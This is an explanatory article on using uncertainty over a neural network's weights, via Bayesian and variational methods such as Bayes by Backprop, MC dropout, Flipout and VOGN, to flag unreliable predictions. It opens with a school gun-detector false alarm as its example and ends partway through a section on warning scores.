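# Uncertainty over a neural network's weights as a warning that its predictions are unreliable

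## The idea and the assumptions it rests on

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers it learns in training, rather than one fixed value for each. Each sample from that distribution is a complete network. If the sampled networks give different answers for an input, their disagreement can serve as a warning that the prediction is unreliable. Nobody can compute the exact distribution for a network of practical size, so researchers often use variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to it by optimisation. The approach dates from the early 1990s. People who rely on classifiers want such a warning because an ordinary network's confidence in its answers often fails to provide one.

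### A confident mistake

Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, uses software that looks for guns in security-camera footage. In 2025 the software mistook a student's bag of Doritos for a gun, and police handcuffed the student, Taki Allen. Campus Security Today's *One Incident Shows How AI Still Isn't the Perfect Solution* (2025) reports that the district's security department reviewed and cancelled the alert, but the principal did not know this and asked the school's resource officer to step in, and the officer called the police. The system had been running since 2023 on more than 7,000 cameras. Its maker, Omnilert, attributed the error to odd lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen was holding it, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*.

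Detectors of this sort normally raise an alert when their score for "gun" passes a threshold. The score at Kenwood was high enough to trigger an alert, but a high score alone can't distinguish a gun from an oddly lit snack.

The usual way of computing such scores helps to explain why. Most classifiers compute a raw score $z_k$ for each class $k$ and convert the raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax:

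$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Softmax probabilities must add up to 1 across the classes the network has, even when the input belongs to none of them. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that is shown a cactus and must still divide all the probability between cat and dog. Softmax also uses an exponential, which can turn a modest gap in raw scores into near certainty. If one of two classes scores 5 points above the other, it gets a probability of 99.3%, and an unfamiliar input can produce a gap that large. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits returned a confidence of 91% when given random noise.

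But the same paper also reports that wrong answers tend to get lower softmax probabilities than right ones, so even this flawed number has some value for ranking answers by how far to trust them. The network already computes it, so a warning that takes more computation has to work better to be worth using.

A softmax probability is also limited because it comes from a single setting of the weights. It reflects how that one network divides the classes, but not how a different network that does just as well on the training data would divide them. A distribution over weights addresses this limitation.

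### Many networks that fit the same data

Write $w$ for the whole list of weights. For an input $x$, the network with those weights assigns each possible answer $y$ a probability

$$p(y \mid x, w).$$

The training data $D$ are pairs of inputs and correct answers $(x_i, y_i)$. The likelihood of a weight setting is the probability it gives to all the correct training answers together:

$$p(D \mid w) = \prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, w).$$

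Ordinary training searches for one $w$ that makes this large. Bayesian inference adds a prior, a distribution that expresses which weights are plausible before any data arrive. A common choice makes every weight Gaussian around zero, with some standard deviation $s$:

$$p(w) = \prod_j \mathcal{N}(w_j \mid 0, s^2).$$

Bayes' rule combines the two into the weight posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the training data and the prior:

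$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

To predict, one averages the predictions of all weight settings, counting each in proportion to its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw.$$

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) describes averaging predictions over the distribution of weights as using an ensemble of infinitely many networks. In practice, one draws a handful of weight settings and averages their predictions. If the individual predictions disagree, that is a warning that the average may be unreliable.

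Weight settings that fit the same data can make different predictions elsewhere because the data may not determine every weight. Take a model with two weights that predicts $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. Suppose that in every training example the two inputs are equal and the right answer is twice their common value. The data then determine only that $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. The settings (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all correctly predict 6 for the input (3, 3). For the input (1, 0), which is unlike any training example, they predict 2, 1 and 0. With a Gaussian prior of standard deviation 1 on each weight and no noise in the answers, the prediction at (1, 0) has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.71, while the prediction at (3, 3) has a standard deviation of zero.

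Many different settings of a neural network's weights can fit the same training data. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) describes an early example with 521 weights and only 105 training cases. Some differences in the weights are harmless, because swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the list of weights but none of the predictions. The quantity to watch is therefore disagreement among predictions, since spread in the weights matters only where it causes them to disagree.

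### What more data would fix

In the two-weight example, nobody knows how the total of 2 divides between $w_1$ and $w_2$. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more training data could remove. Here one example with unequal inputs would remove it, but more examples with equal inputs would not. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. If a sloppily written digit could be a 4 or a 9, training on more such digits will leave it just as ambiguous. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) make the same distinction in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* and class uncertainty about the weights as epistemic.

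A single softmax output does not separate ambiguity in the input from uncertainty about the weights. Suppose the averaged prediction for a digit is 50% "4" and 50% "9". If every sampled network returned 50–50, the networks agree and the digit is probably just ambiguous. If half of them returned 99% for "4" and the other half 99% for "9", the average is the same, but the networks disagree because the weights are uncertain. Measures such as mutual information quantify this disagreement.

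Epistemic uncertainty matters most under distribution shift, when the inputs met in use differ from those in the training data. Ovadia and colleagues tested digit classifiers on rotated and displaced digits, for which one of the ten answers was still right. They also tested them on out-of-distribution inputs, which are of a kind absent from the training data and for which every available answer is wrong. The Doritos bag is more like the rotated digits, because a correct answer ("no gun") was available and the software missed it.

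Shift also limits how much rescaling a network's confidence can help. A network is well calibrated if its confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Engineers can use held-out data to rescale a network's confidence until this roughly holds. But Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration on held-out data did not guarantee good calibration once the inputs shifted.

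Deep ensembles are another way to get many networks, and they often serve as a comparison. Developers train several networks separately, each from a different random start, and average their predictions. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks. They class the method as non-Bayesian, but the networks are also weight settings that fit the data, and their disagreement can also warn that a prediction is unreliable.

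Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) aims to sample from the exact posterior. It treats a weight setting as the position of a ball on a landscape where lower ground means higher posterior probability. The algorithm gives the ball a random push, uses the network's gradients to simulate its roll for a while, and then accepts or rejects the new position by a rule that corrects for errors in the simulation. Over a long enough run, the collected positions approach a sample from the true posterior. HMC is slow, and for large networks researchers use it mainly as a reference for judging faster methods.

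### From MacKay to Graves

MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, showed how to put error bars on a network's weights and output by training the network to one good setting of the weights and then fitting a Gaussian around it, including the covariances between weights. MacKay's *The evidence framework applied to classification networks* made an argument close to the modern criticism of softmax, that a classifier's output should be an average over the posterior. In practice, this meant "moderating" the outputs of the single most probable network.

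Hinton and van Camp came to the subject from data compression. They considered how to send the correct training answers to someone who has only the inputs. One way is to send a network's weights, followed by corrections wherever the network is wrong. A less precise weight takes fewer bits to send, so only the weights that matter should be precise. They gave each weight a mean and a variance and trained both to minimise the total bits needed for the weights and the corrections. This was the first variational posterior for a neural network, meaning a simpler distribution, fitted by optimisation, that approximates the true posterior over the weights.

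It was also mean-field, meaning that every weight varied independently of every other. That assumption is false in the two-weight example, where $w_2$ has to fall whenever $w_1$ rises. Hinton and van Camp reported that MacKay had found significant covariances between weights when fitting a Gaussian after training. They suggested that their own method would push the weights towards independence during training, but said it was not clear how much their simplification lost.

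Their small experiment used a 521-weight network to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules. Its squared error on 420 test cases was 0.286 times the error from always guessing the average, compared with 0.317 for ordinary weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.967 with no penalty on the weights. The solution with the lowest total loss was a useless network that ignored its inputs and predicted the average, which they called "a serious embarrassment". They avoided this by phasing in the part of the loss that came from the weights.

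*Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* (Neal, 1992) showed that Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), then called hybrid Monte Carlo, could approximate the true predictive distribution as closely as desired without assuming a Gaussian posterior, though it required a lot of computation. Neal's thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks* (1995), reported good results from large networks on small data sets, provided the priors suited networks of that size.

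Variational methods then received little attention for eighteen years. Graves (2011), in *Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks*, attributed this to the integrals they required, which were hard to solve for even the simplest networks and generally impossible for more complex ones. Graves avoided solving them by drawing a random set of weights from the variational posterior, computing the ordinary training gradient at those weights, and using it to update the posterior's means and variances. This works for almost any network that gradient descent can train. On a speech-recognition network with 139,536 weights, it gave a phoneme error rate of 23.8%, compared with 27.1% for ordinary maximum-likelihood training.

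For prediction, Graves recommended using only the single most probable weight setting, because this "appears to work well in practice". That may well be true for accuracy, but it discards the disagreement between predictions from different plausible weight settings. Graves, like Hinton and van Camp before him, wanted uncertain weights as a guard against overfitting, and neither paper tested them as a warning of unreliable predictions. Blundell and colleagues returned to that second purpose in 2015. They complained that ordinary networks make overly confident decisions, and proposed Bayes by Backprop, an algorithm that fits a mean and a standard deviation for each weight by ordinary gradient descent.

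### Four premises

The case for using disagreement as a warning depends on four assumptions, which can fail separately. For instance, a deep ensemble uses no variational approximation, but its members must still disagree on inputs where their predictions are unreliable.

1. Where a model is likely to be wrong, the weight settings that fit its data disagree. Consider the gun detector again. If some well-fitting settings respond to the outline of a hand around an object and others to the texture of metal, they will split over a shiny bag of crisps. If all of them respond to the outline, they will all return "gun", and there will be no warning from even a perfect posterior. The same goes for mistakes in the training labels, which every well-fitting setting may learn alike.

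2. A variational approximation preserves that disagreement. The fitted distribution is simpler than the posterior by design, so it has to leave something out. What it leaves out could be irrelevant to the predictions, or it could be exactly the combinations of weights that disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

3. A score computed from the disagreement separates wrong predictions from right ones well enough to act on. Acting usually means selective prediction: the system answers when the score is below a threshold and refers the rest to a person or another system. On a network of 7,000 cameras, a score that flags too much will swamp the people who review the alerts, and one that flags too little will let the next bag of crisps through. And it has to do better than the softmax probability, which costs nothing extra.

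4. All this is affordable at the size of the deployed model. Blundell and colleagues put the price of their method at roughly double the number of parameters, and each sampled network also needs its own pass over the input. That is a trifle for Graves's 139,536 weights. For a language model with many billions it is a serious expense, and paying it would not by itself guarantee that the fitted distribution looks anything like the posterior.

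## How a network learns a distribution over its weights

Training adjusts the settings of a variational posterior, usually a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, to bring it as close as possible to the weight posterior. The weight posterior cannot be computed exactly, so closeness has to be measured without it.

### The objective

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares a distribution $q$ with a distribution $p$ by averaging the logarithm of their ratio over draws from $q$:

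$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log \frac{q(w)}{p(w)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of the distributions. If $q$ is a fair coin and $p$ is a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.51 with $q$ first and 0.37 with $p$ first. Variational inference puts the variational posterior first because it is easy to draw samples from, unlike the weight posterior.

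Write $q(w \mid \theta)$ for the variational posterior, where $\theta$ stands for all its means and standard deviations. Using Bayes' rule to expand the weight posterior gives

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w \mid \theta) \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big) = \log p(D) + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w \mid \theta) \,\|\, p(w)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right].$$

The term $p(D)$ is the part of Bayes' rule that makes the exact posterior intractable. But it does not depend on $\theta$, so training can ignore it and minimise the rest:

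$$\mathcal{F}(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(w \mid \theta) \,\|\, p(w)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid w)\right].$$

Many papers flip the sign and maximise $-\mathcal{F}$, the expected log-likelihood minus the divergence from the prior. They call it the evidence lower bound because it cannot exceed $\log p(D)$. The gap between the two is exactly the divergence from the true posterior, as Grosse and Ba point out in their lecture slides *Bayesian Neural Nets*. Both conventions are common, so it helps to check which one a paper uses before copying its formula.

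The expected log-likelihood rewards weights that fit the data. On its own it would shrink the variational posterior to a spike at the best-fitting weights, and there would be no disagreement left to measure. The divergence from the prior prevents this. For one weight with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, it equals

$$\log\frac{s}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + \mu^2}{2s^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

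The logarithm grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches zero, so the penalty is large for a weight that is nearly certain. The $\mu^2$ term is ordinary weight decay on the mean, as *Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) notes. If a weight makes no difference to the fit, returning it to the prior, with $\mu = 0$ and $\sigma = s$, minimizes the penalty. A weight that the data determine precisely ends up with a small $\sigma$.

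### One update, with numbers

Gradient descent on $\mathcal{F}$ requires differentiating an average over $q$ with respect to the parameters of $q$, the mean and standard deviation of each weight. Bayes by Backprop draws noise from a fixed distribution and computes each weight from the noise and these parameters. The weight then depends smoothly on the parameters, so ordinary backpropagation applies.

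One example is a model with a single weight $w$ that predicts $wx$. The answers have Gaussian noise of variance 1, the prior on $w$ is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the only training example is $x = 1$, $y = 2$. The exact posterior is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.71, so approximations can be checked against it.

The algorithm stores the standard deviation as $\sigma = \log(1 + e^{\rho})$, which is positive for any $\rho$. Start with $\mu = 0$ and $\rho = -0.433$, so that $\sigma = 0.5$, and use a learning rate of 0.1. For each draw, the quantity to reduce is

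$$f(w, \theta) = \log q(w \mid \theta) - \log p(w) - \log p(D \mid w),$$

whose average over draws is $\mathcal{F}$. An update then goes as follows.

1. Draw noise $\epsilon$ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose it comes out at 0.4.
2. Form the weight: $w = \mu + \log(1 + e^{\rho})\,\epsilon = 0 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$.
3. Compute the gradient of $f$ with respect to $w$. The data contribute $w - 2 = -1.8$, the prior contributes $w = 0.2$, and $\log q$ contributes $-\epsilon/\sigma = -0.8$. The total is $-2.4$.
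4. Compute the gradient for the mean, which adds the direct effect of $\mu$ on $\log q$: $\Delta_\mu = -2.4 + 0.8 = -1.6$.
5. Compute the gradient for $\rho$, which scales the gradient from step 3 and adds the direct effect of $\rho$ on $\log q$:

$$\Delta_\rho = \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\,\frac{\epsilon}{1 + e^{-\rho}} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \rho} = -0.378 - 0.661 = -1.039.$$

6. Subtract 0.1 times each gradient. The mean rises from 0 to 0.16. The value of $\rho$ rises from $-0.433$ to $-0.329$, which takes the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.54.

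Both settings have moved towards the exact posterior. Over many draws, the gradient for the mean averages $2\mu - 2$, which is zero at $\mu = 1$. The gradient for $\rho$ averages a positive multiple of $2\sigma - 1/\sigma$, which is zero at $\sigma = 0.71$. With small enough steps, the updates therefore settle around the exact posterior.

In a real network, the same steps run on all the weights at once. Backpropagation computes the part of the gradient that comes from the data. The updates to the mean and standard deviation both use this part, so learning the standard deviation doesn't need a second backward pass. Blundell and colleagues point out that their gradients are unbiased, meaning correct on average, unlike those of Graves. However, the fit will no longer be exact, because of the mean-field assumption.

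### The prior and the minibatches

The algorithm evaluates $\log p(w)$ only at the sampled weights, so the prior does not have to be one whose divergence has a neat formula. Blundell and colleagues used this freedom to mix two Gaussians, both centred on zero:

$$p(w) = \prod_j \Big[\pi\, \mathcal{N}(w_j \mid 0, \sigma_1^2) + (1-\pi)\, \mathcal{N}(w_j \mid 0, \sigma_2^2)\Big].$$

The scale-mixture prior combines two Gaussians, a narrow one that concentrates many weights near zero and a wide one that leaves room for a few large weights. "Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks" tried standard deviations between 0.14 and 1 for the wide Gaussian and between 0.0003 and 0.0025 for the narrow one, and chose among them with a validation set.

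"Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks" also reports that learning the prior's settings by gradient descent, along with everything else, gave worse results. Its explanation is that a prior has only a few settings, so it adapts much faster than the posterior. The prior quickly fits the network's poor initial weights, then penalises the posterior for moving away from them.

Training on minibatches, small random portions of the data, raises a question of bookkeeping. The log-likelihood is a sum over examples, so it divides naturally among the minibatches. But the divergence from the prior belongs to the whole data set and should count once per pass through it. Graves gave each of $M$ minibatches an equal share, $1/M$. Blundell and colleagues found that a steeply falling share worked well:

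$$\pi_i = \frac{2^{M-i}}{2^M - 1}.$$

(This $\pi_i$ is unrelated to the $\pi$ in the prior.) The first minibatch gets about half the divergence, the second about a quarter, and the tenth about a thousandth. The prior therefore mainly influences the start of each pass, and the data mainly influence the rest. If the divergence were not divided among the minibatches, it would count about 390 times over with 50,000 training images in minibatches of 128, and most of the weights would stay close to the prior.

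### The 2015 experiments

Blundell and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using networks with two hidden layers. They compared it with plain training and with dropout, which sets random units to zero at each training step to reduce overfitting. The table shows the percentage of test digits that each network misclassified.

| Method | 400 units per layer | 800 units | 1200 units |
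|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 1.83 | 1.84 | 1.88 |
| Dropout | 1.51 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Bayes by Backprop, Gaussian prior | 1.82 | 1.99 | 2.04 |
| Bayes by Backprop, scale-mixture prior | 1.36 | 1.34 | 1.32 |

The test set has 10,000 images, so the difference at 1200 units between an error of 1.32% and dropout's 1.36% is four images. At 800 units, dropout misread one fewer. The choice of prior mattered much more. With a single Gaussian as the prior, the 1200-unit network misread 72 more images than with the scale mixture, and did worse than plain training. Each training iteration took about twice as long as with dropout.

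The learned spread did tell them which weights the network could do without. They ranked the weights of a 1200-unit network by the ratio $|\mu|/\sigma$ and set the lowest to zero. Removing 75% of the 2.4 million weights left the error at 1.24%, and removing 95% raised it only to 1.29%. (This was a network from the end of training, which is why the starting figure is lower than in the table.)

"Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks" tests regression on noisy points generated from a wavy curve, with part of the input range left empty. In the empty part, an ordinary network produced one extrapolation with almost no variance. With Bayes by Backprop, the interquartile range (the middle half of the sampled predictions) widened away from the data. A warning needs this behaviour, but the evidence is a plot of one curve, and the paper does not report how often the true values fell inside the range.

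They also turned a data set of mushrooms into a bandit problem, in which an agent learns by choosing actions and seeing only the rewards of those it chose. The agent gained 5 points for eating an edible mushroom. For eating a poisonous one, it lost 35 points half the time and gained 5 otherwise, an average of $-15$. It got nothing for leaving a mushroom alone. The Bayesian agent used Thompson sampling, drawing weights from the variational posterior and taking the action with the highest predicted reward under those weights. (The printed algorithm has "minimises", evidently a slip.) Uncertainty in the weights makes the agent's choices vary, so it explores while it knows little, and its choices vary less as it learns.

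A greedy agent with an ordinary network ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps. The Bayesian agent tried both actions from the start and soon chose almost perfectly. An agent that took a random action 5% of the time kept exploring too much. These results are averages over five runs.

None of these experiments tested whether spread predicts error on individual inputs. The MNIST table reports how many digits the networks misread, but Blundell and colleagues did not check whether the sampled networks disagreed more about those digits than about the rest. The bandit experiment comes closest, since the agent acted on its uncertainty and did better as a result. But its score is a running total, and a spread that was large early and small later could produce a similar total without being larger for the mushrooms the agent was more likely to misjudge.

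### Reducing the noise in training

In the worked example, a draw of $-0.4$ instead of 0.4 would have moved the mean to 0.24 rather than 0.16. Noise like this slows training down. A larger minibatch does not average it out, because in the usual implementation all the examples in a minibatch share one draw of the weights. Drawing separate weights for each example would solve the problem, but it would take much more memory and time.

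Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, moved the randomness from the weights to the units they feed. A unit's input is a weighted sum. If the weights are independent Gaussians with means $\mu_i$ and standard deviations $\sigma_i$, and the incoming values are $a_i$, then the sum is also Gaussian:

$$b \sim \mathcal{N}\Big(\sum_i a_i \mu_i,\; \sum_i a_i^2 \sigma_i^2\Big).$$

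So one can draw $b$ directly, separately for each example. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units, that takes a thousand random numbers per example instead of a million. In one test, a pass through the data took 7.4 seconds, compared with 1,635 seconds when weights were sampled separately for each example. Early in training, the variance of the top layer's gradients was about a sixth of what it was when examples shared one draw of the weights. Drawing $b$ directly improves the gradient estimate without changing the variational posterior.

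The formula is exact only for fully connected layers that use each weight once per example. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights across an image, and recurrent networks reuse them at each step of a sequence. Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, found a method that covers these too. It makes one random perturbation $\widehat{\Delta W}$ of the weight matrix per minibatch, then flips the signs of its entries differently for each example $n$:

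$$\Delta W_n = \widehat{\Delta W} \circ r_n s_n^{\top}.$$

Here $r_n$ and $s_n$ are random lists of $+1$ and $-1$, and $\circ$ multiplies matching entries. If the shared draw shifts a weight by 0.3, the shift is $+0.3$ for about half the examples and $-0.3$ for the rest, so averaging over the examples cancels much of the error. Each perturbation still has the right distribution, provided the weights vary independently and symmetrically around their means. The computation needs two matrix multiplications instead of one.

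Wen and colleagues found that gradient noise stopped falling at a minibatch size somewhere between 100 and 1,000 with shared draws, but with Flipout it kept falling in proportion to minibatch size up to about 8,000, the largest they tried. Training Bayes by Backprop on minibatches of 8,192 took about a third as many iterations with Flipout as with shared draws. Each Flipout iteration takes roughly twice as much computation, so the net speedup was a factor of 1.5. BLoB, a method for fine-tuning language models, later adopted Flipout.

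### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches units off at random during training, but normally leaves them all on when the network makes predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, kept switching units off at random during prediction, ran each input through the network several times, and treated the results as the predictions of networks sampled from a posterior. This method, called Monte Carlo dropout, became popular because it needs no extra parameters or changes to training, so it works on any network already trained with dropout.

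Gal and Ghahramani argued that training a network with ordinary dropout and weight decay approximately minimises the divergence between a variational distribution over its weights and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model related to very wide networks. In the variational distribution, each column of a weight matrix randomly takes either its learned values or zeros.

They illustrated the idea by rotating a handwritten 1 through twelve images and passing each through a digit classifier 100 times. The classifier called the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. The spread of the softmax probabilities was extremely large for the two images it called 5, as it should be if it is to serve as a warning. They did not report a large spread for the last five, which the classifier also got wrong.

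In a regression test on atmospheric carbon dioxide, the network's extrapolation was badly wrong, but its sampled predictions spread out away from the data. How far they spread depended on the activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies to its input. The spread kept growing with distance from the data for rectified linear units but stayed bounded for tanh units, whose outputs level off.

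Gal and Ghahramani also compared dropout with Graves's method on ten regression data sets, using the log-likelihood of held-out answers, which depends on both the accuracy of the predictions and the quality of the stated uncertainty. Dropout scored higher on all ten. On Boston house prices, it scored $-2.46$ against $-2.90$. But the same network scored $-2.59$ with the dropout rate set to zero, which removes all randomness, so most of its lead on this data set came from something other than disagreement between sampled networks.

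Critics soon disputed whether the method is Bayesian. One objection came from *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018), whose co-author Ghahramani had also helped write the original paper. Dropout puts all its probability on isolated settings of the weights, but a smooth posterior gives each of those settings zero probability. The ratio inside the KL divergence therefore has a zero denominator, and the divergence is undefined. Hron and colleagues proposed blurring the isolated points slightly, or rounding the weights to a grid, and taking the limit as the blur or grid spacing shrinks to zero. This gives a legitimate objective, but it is no longer the KL divergence.

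In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) went further and called the method "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a regression model with ten weights, for which the exact posterior is a single Gaussian. Dropout replaced it with 1,024 separate points, one for each way of switching the ten weights on or off, so the many peaks came from the method rather than the data. None of these points was the true model, so dropout gave the true model zero probability.

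For the purpose of a warning, giving the true model zero probability is not a serious defect. A deep ensemble almost certainly does so too, because it is a finite set of networks. The source of the spread matters more. In the one-weight model, suppose there are now 99 training examples, all with $x = 1$ and answers that average 2. The exact posterior has a standard deviation of 0.1, and more examples would narrow it further. Dropout at a rate of 50% learns a value of about 2 and then returns either 2 or 0, with a standard deviation of about 1, and this would stay the same even with 99 million examples. The effect is milder in a large network, which can distribute its computation over many units so that dropping some of them hardly changes its predictions on familiar inputs. But the person who sets the dropout rate still directly influences how much the sampled networks disagree.

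Le Folgoc and colleagues observe that in practice people choose the dropout rate by hand to suit a measure such as accuracy. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) still takes this approach, settling on 12.5% after a search in which accuracy peaked between 8% and 18%. The best rate for accuracy need not be the rate at which disagreement between predictions best reflects uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that Monte Carlo dropout is popular, but that several papers have found alternatives that outperform it.

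One remedy is to learn the rate, which Kingma and colleagues did with a version of dropout that multiplies each weight by Gaussian noise and fits the amount of noise through the variational objective. For the mathematics to match dropout training, the prior had to be uniform on the logarithm of each weight's size, with density proportional to $1/|w|$. But the area under that curve near zero is infinite. *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017), an early version of a paper by Hron and colleagues, showed that with ordinary networks the posterior usually can't be normalised, so there is no proper posterior to approximate. The training procedure may still give good results, but Hron and colleagues suggest interpreting it as ordinary fitting with a penalty. Under that interpretation, the learned noise no longer represents uncertainty about the weights.

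### Richer posteriors

Other researchers kept the variational objective but dropped the mean-field assumption. A Gaussian with a full covariance matrix could represent the dependence between every pair of weights, but the matrix needs an entry for each pair. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, so its covariance matrix has $10^{12}$ entries.

A matrix Gaussian cuts this down by assuming that the dependence between two weights is the product of a factor for their rows and a factor for their columns. The same layer then needs two matrices of a million entries each. Another economical choice combines a separate variance for each weight with a few shared directions in which many weights move together:

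$$\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(a) + U U^{\top},$$

where $U$ has one row per weight and only a few columns. A single column would be enough to record the dependence in the two-weight example.

All of these distributions have a single peak. Normalising flows can represent more complicated shapes by passing simple random noise through a learned function that stretches and bends it. The function has to be invertible so that $\log q(w \mid \theta)$, which appears in the objective, can be computed. Le Folgoc and colleagues describe such methods as the most expressive available, but say they require complicated training or restrictive conditions on the function.

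More flexible distributions are also harder to fit, so training may never reach the better approximation that a richer family can contain. On their ten-weight regression problem, Le Folgoc and colleagues reported divergences from the exact posterior of 3.19 for independent weights, 1.70 with one shared direction, 3.80 with two, 4.25 with four and 0.84 with ten. They measured the divergence in the opposite direction from the one that training minimises, so it was not guaranteed to fall steadily as shared directions were added. But they also found that standard training failed to converge properly even on simple checks, and they had to draw their samples in symmetric pairs to stabilise it.

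### Natural gradients and VOGN

In 2019, variational methods still had a poor record on large networks. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) said that the methods of Graves and of Blundell and colleagues usually converged very slowly on large problems. Osawa and colleagues could find no published results that used these methods to train complex networks on ImageNet, a benchmark of more than a million labelled photographs.

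An ordinary gradient step ignores the shape of the distribution it changes. Moving a Gaussian's mean by 0.1 barely changes the distribution if its standard deviation is 1, but changes it almost entirely if the standard deviation is 0.01. A natural gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the distribution. For a Gaussian with independent weights, the resulting update is much like that of Adam, a standard optimiser that scales each weight's step by a running average of its squared gradients.

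The version that Osawa and colleagues scaled up is Variational Online Gauss-Newton, or VOGN. At each step it draws weights from the current Gaussian and computes a gradient $g_i$ for each of the $M$ examples in the minibatch. It then updates a running average $s$ of the squared gradients and uses it to move the mean:

$$s \leftarrow (1 - \tau\beta)\, s + \beta\, \frac{1}{M}\sum_i g_i^2, \qquad \mu \leftarrow \mu - \alpha\, \frac{\hat g + \tilde\delta \mu}{s + \tilde\delta}.$$

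Here $\hat g$ is the average gradient, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are learning rates, $\tilde\delta$ comes from the prior, and $\tau$ controls how much the prior counts. The variance of each weight follows from the same running average, with $N$ the number of training examples:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N(s + \tilde\delta)}.$$

If changing a weight strongly affects the loss on the examples, $s$ is large and the weight gets a narrow distribution. VOGN squares each example's gradient before averaging, whereas Adam averages before squaring. If two examples have gradients of $+3$ and $-3$, Adam gets 0, as though the weight did not matter, while VOGN gets 9. Computing a separate gradient for each example is the main reason VOGN is slower.

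Osawa and colleagues used VOGN to train the 18-layer network ResNet-18 on ImageNet. It reached a validation accuracy of 67.38%, compared with 66.39% for Adam and 67.79% for plain stochastic gradient descent. VOGN needed about as many passes through the data as Adam, but each pass took 76 seconds instead of 44. Osawa and colleagues also reported well-calibrated probabilities and better uncertainty on out-of-distribution inputs. These results showed that variational training could handle a large image classifier, contrary to earlier complaints, and a later, related optimiser, IVON, extended the approach to language models. But VOGN still treats every weight as independent. Osawa and colleagues also trained a method with richer covariances, Noisy K-FAC, on ImageNet, but did not compare it extensively because tuning it took too long.

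Osawa and colleagues trained VOGN on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images, which in effect enlarges the data set. They made several practical adjustments to get VOGN to work, and accounted for the enlargement by multiplying $N$ by 5 for ImageNet and by 10 for CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They found that the exact factor made little difference to performance. But $N$ also appears in the variance formula, so multiplying it by 10 narrows each weight's distribution by a factor of about three. Anyone who sets a threshold on the disagreement between sampled networks would have to choose a new one after changing the factor.

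## Turning spread in the weights into a warning score

A variational posterior gives every weight a standard deviation, but a warning score must be a single number for each input, high where the prediction is likely to be wrong. Three quantities are easy to confuse. The variance of the weights measures how loosely the data determine them. It is the same for every input, so on its own it can't mark one prediction as less reliable than another, and it can also be a poor guide to how uncertain the predictions are overall. Disagreement measures how much the predictions of networks sampled from the posterior differ on one input. Total predictive entropy measures how uncertain the averaged prediction is, whatever the cause.

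### Wider weights, firmer predictions

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a common view that a learner is more uncertain when its posterior is less concentrated. On this view, more data should narrow the posterior and so make the predictions more certain. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty*, found a case where the predictions became more certain while the posterior widened.

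They trained graph neural networks, which take in a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds, to predict chemical properties. Ordinary layers turned each molecule into 64 numbers, or features. A Bayesian output layer, trained with Bayes by Backprop, combined the features into a prediction. The average standard deviation of the output weights rose from 0.05 with 1% of the training data to 0.11 with 20%, while the average error and the spread of the predictions both fell. The same pattern appeared in five other molecular datasets.

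The arithmetic of the output layer shows how this can happen. If a molecule has features $z_i$ and the weights are independent with standard deviations $\sigma_i$, the variance of the prediction is roughly

$$\sum_i z_i^2 \sigma_i^2.$$

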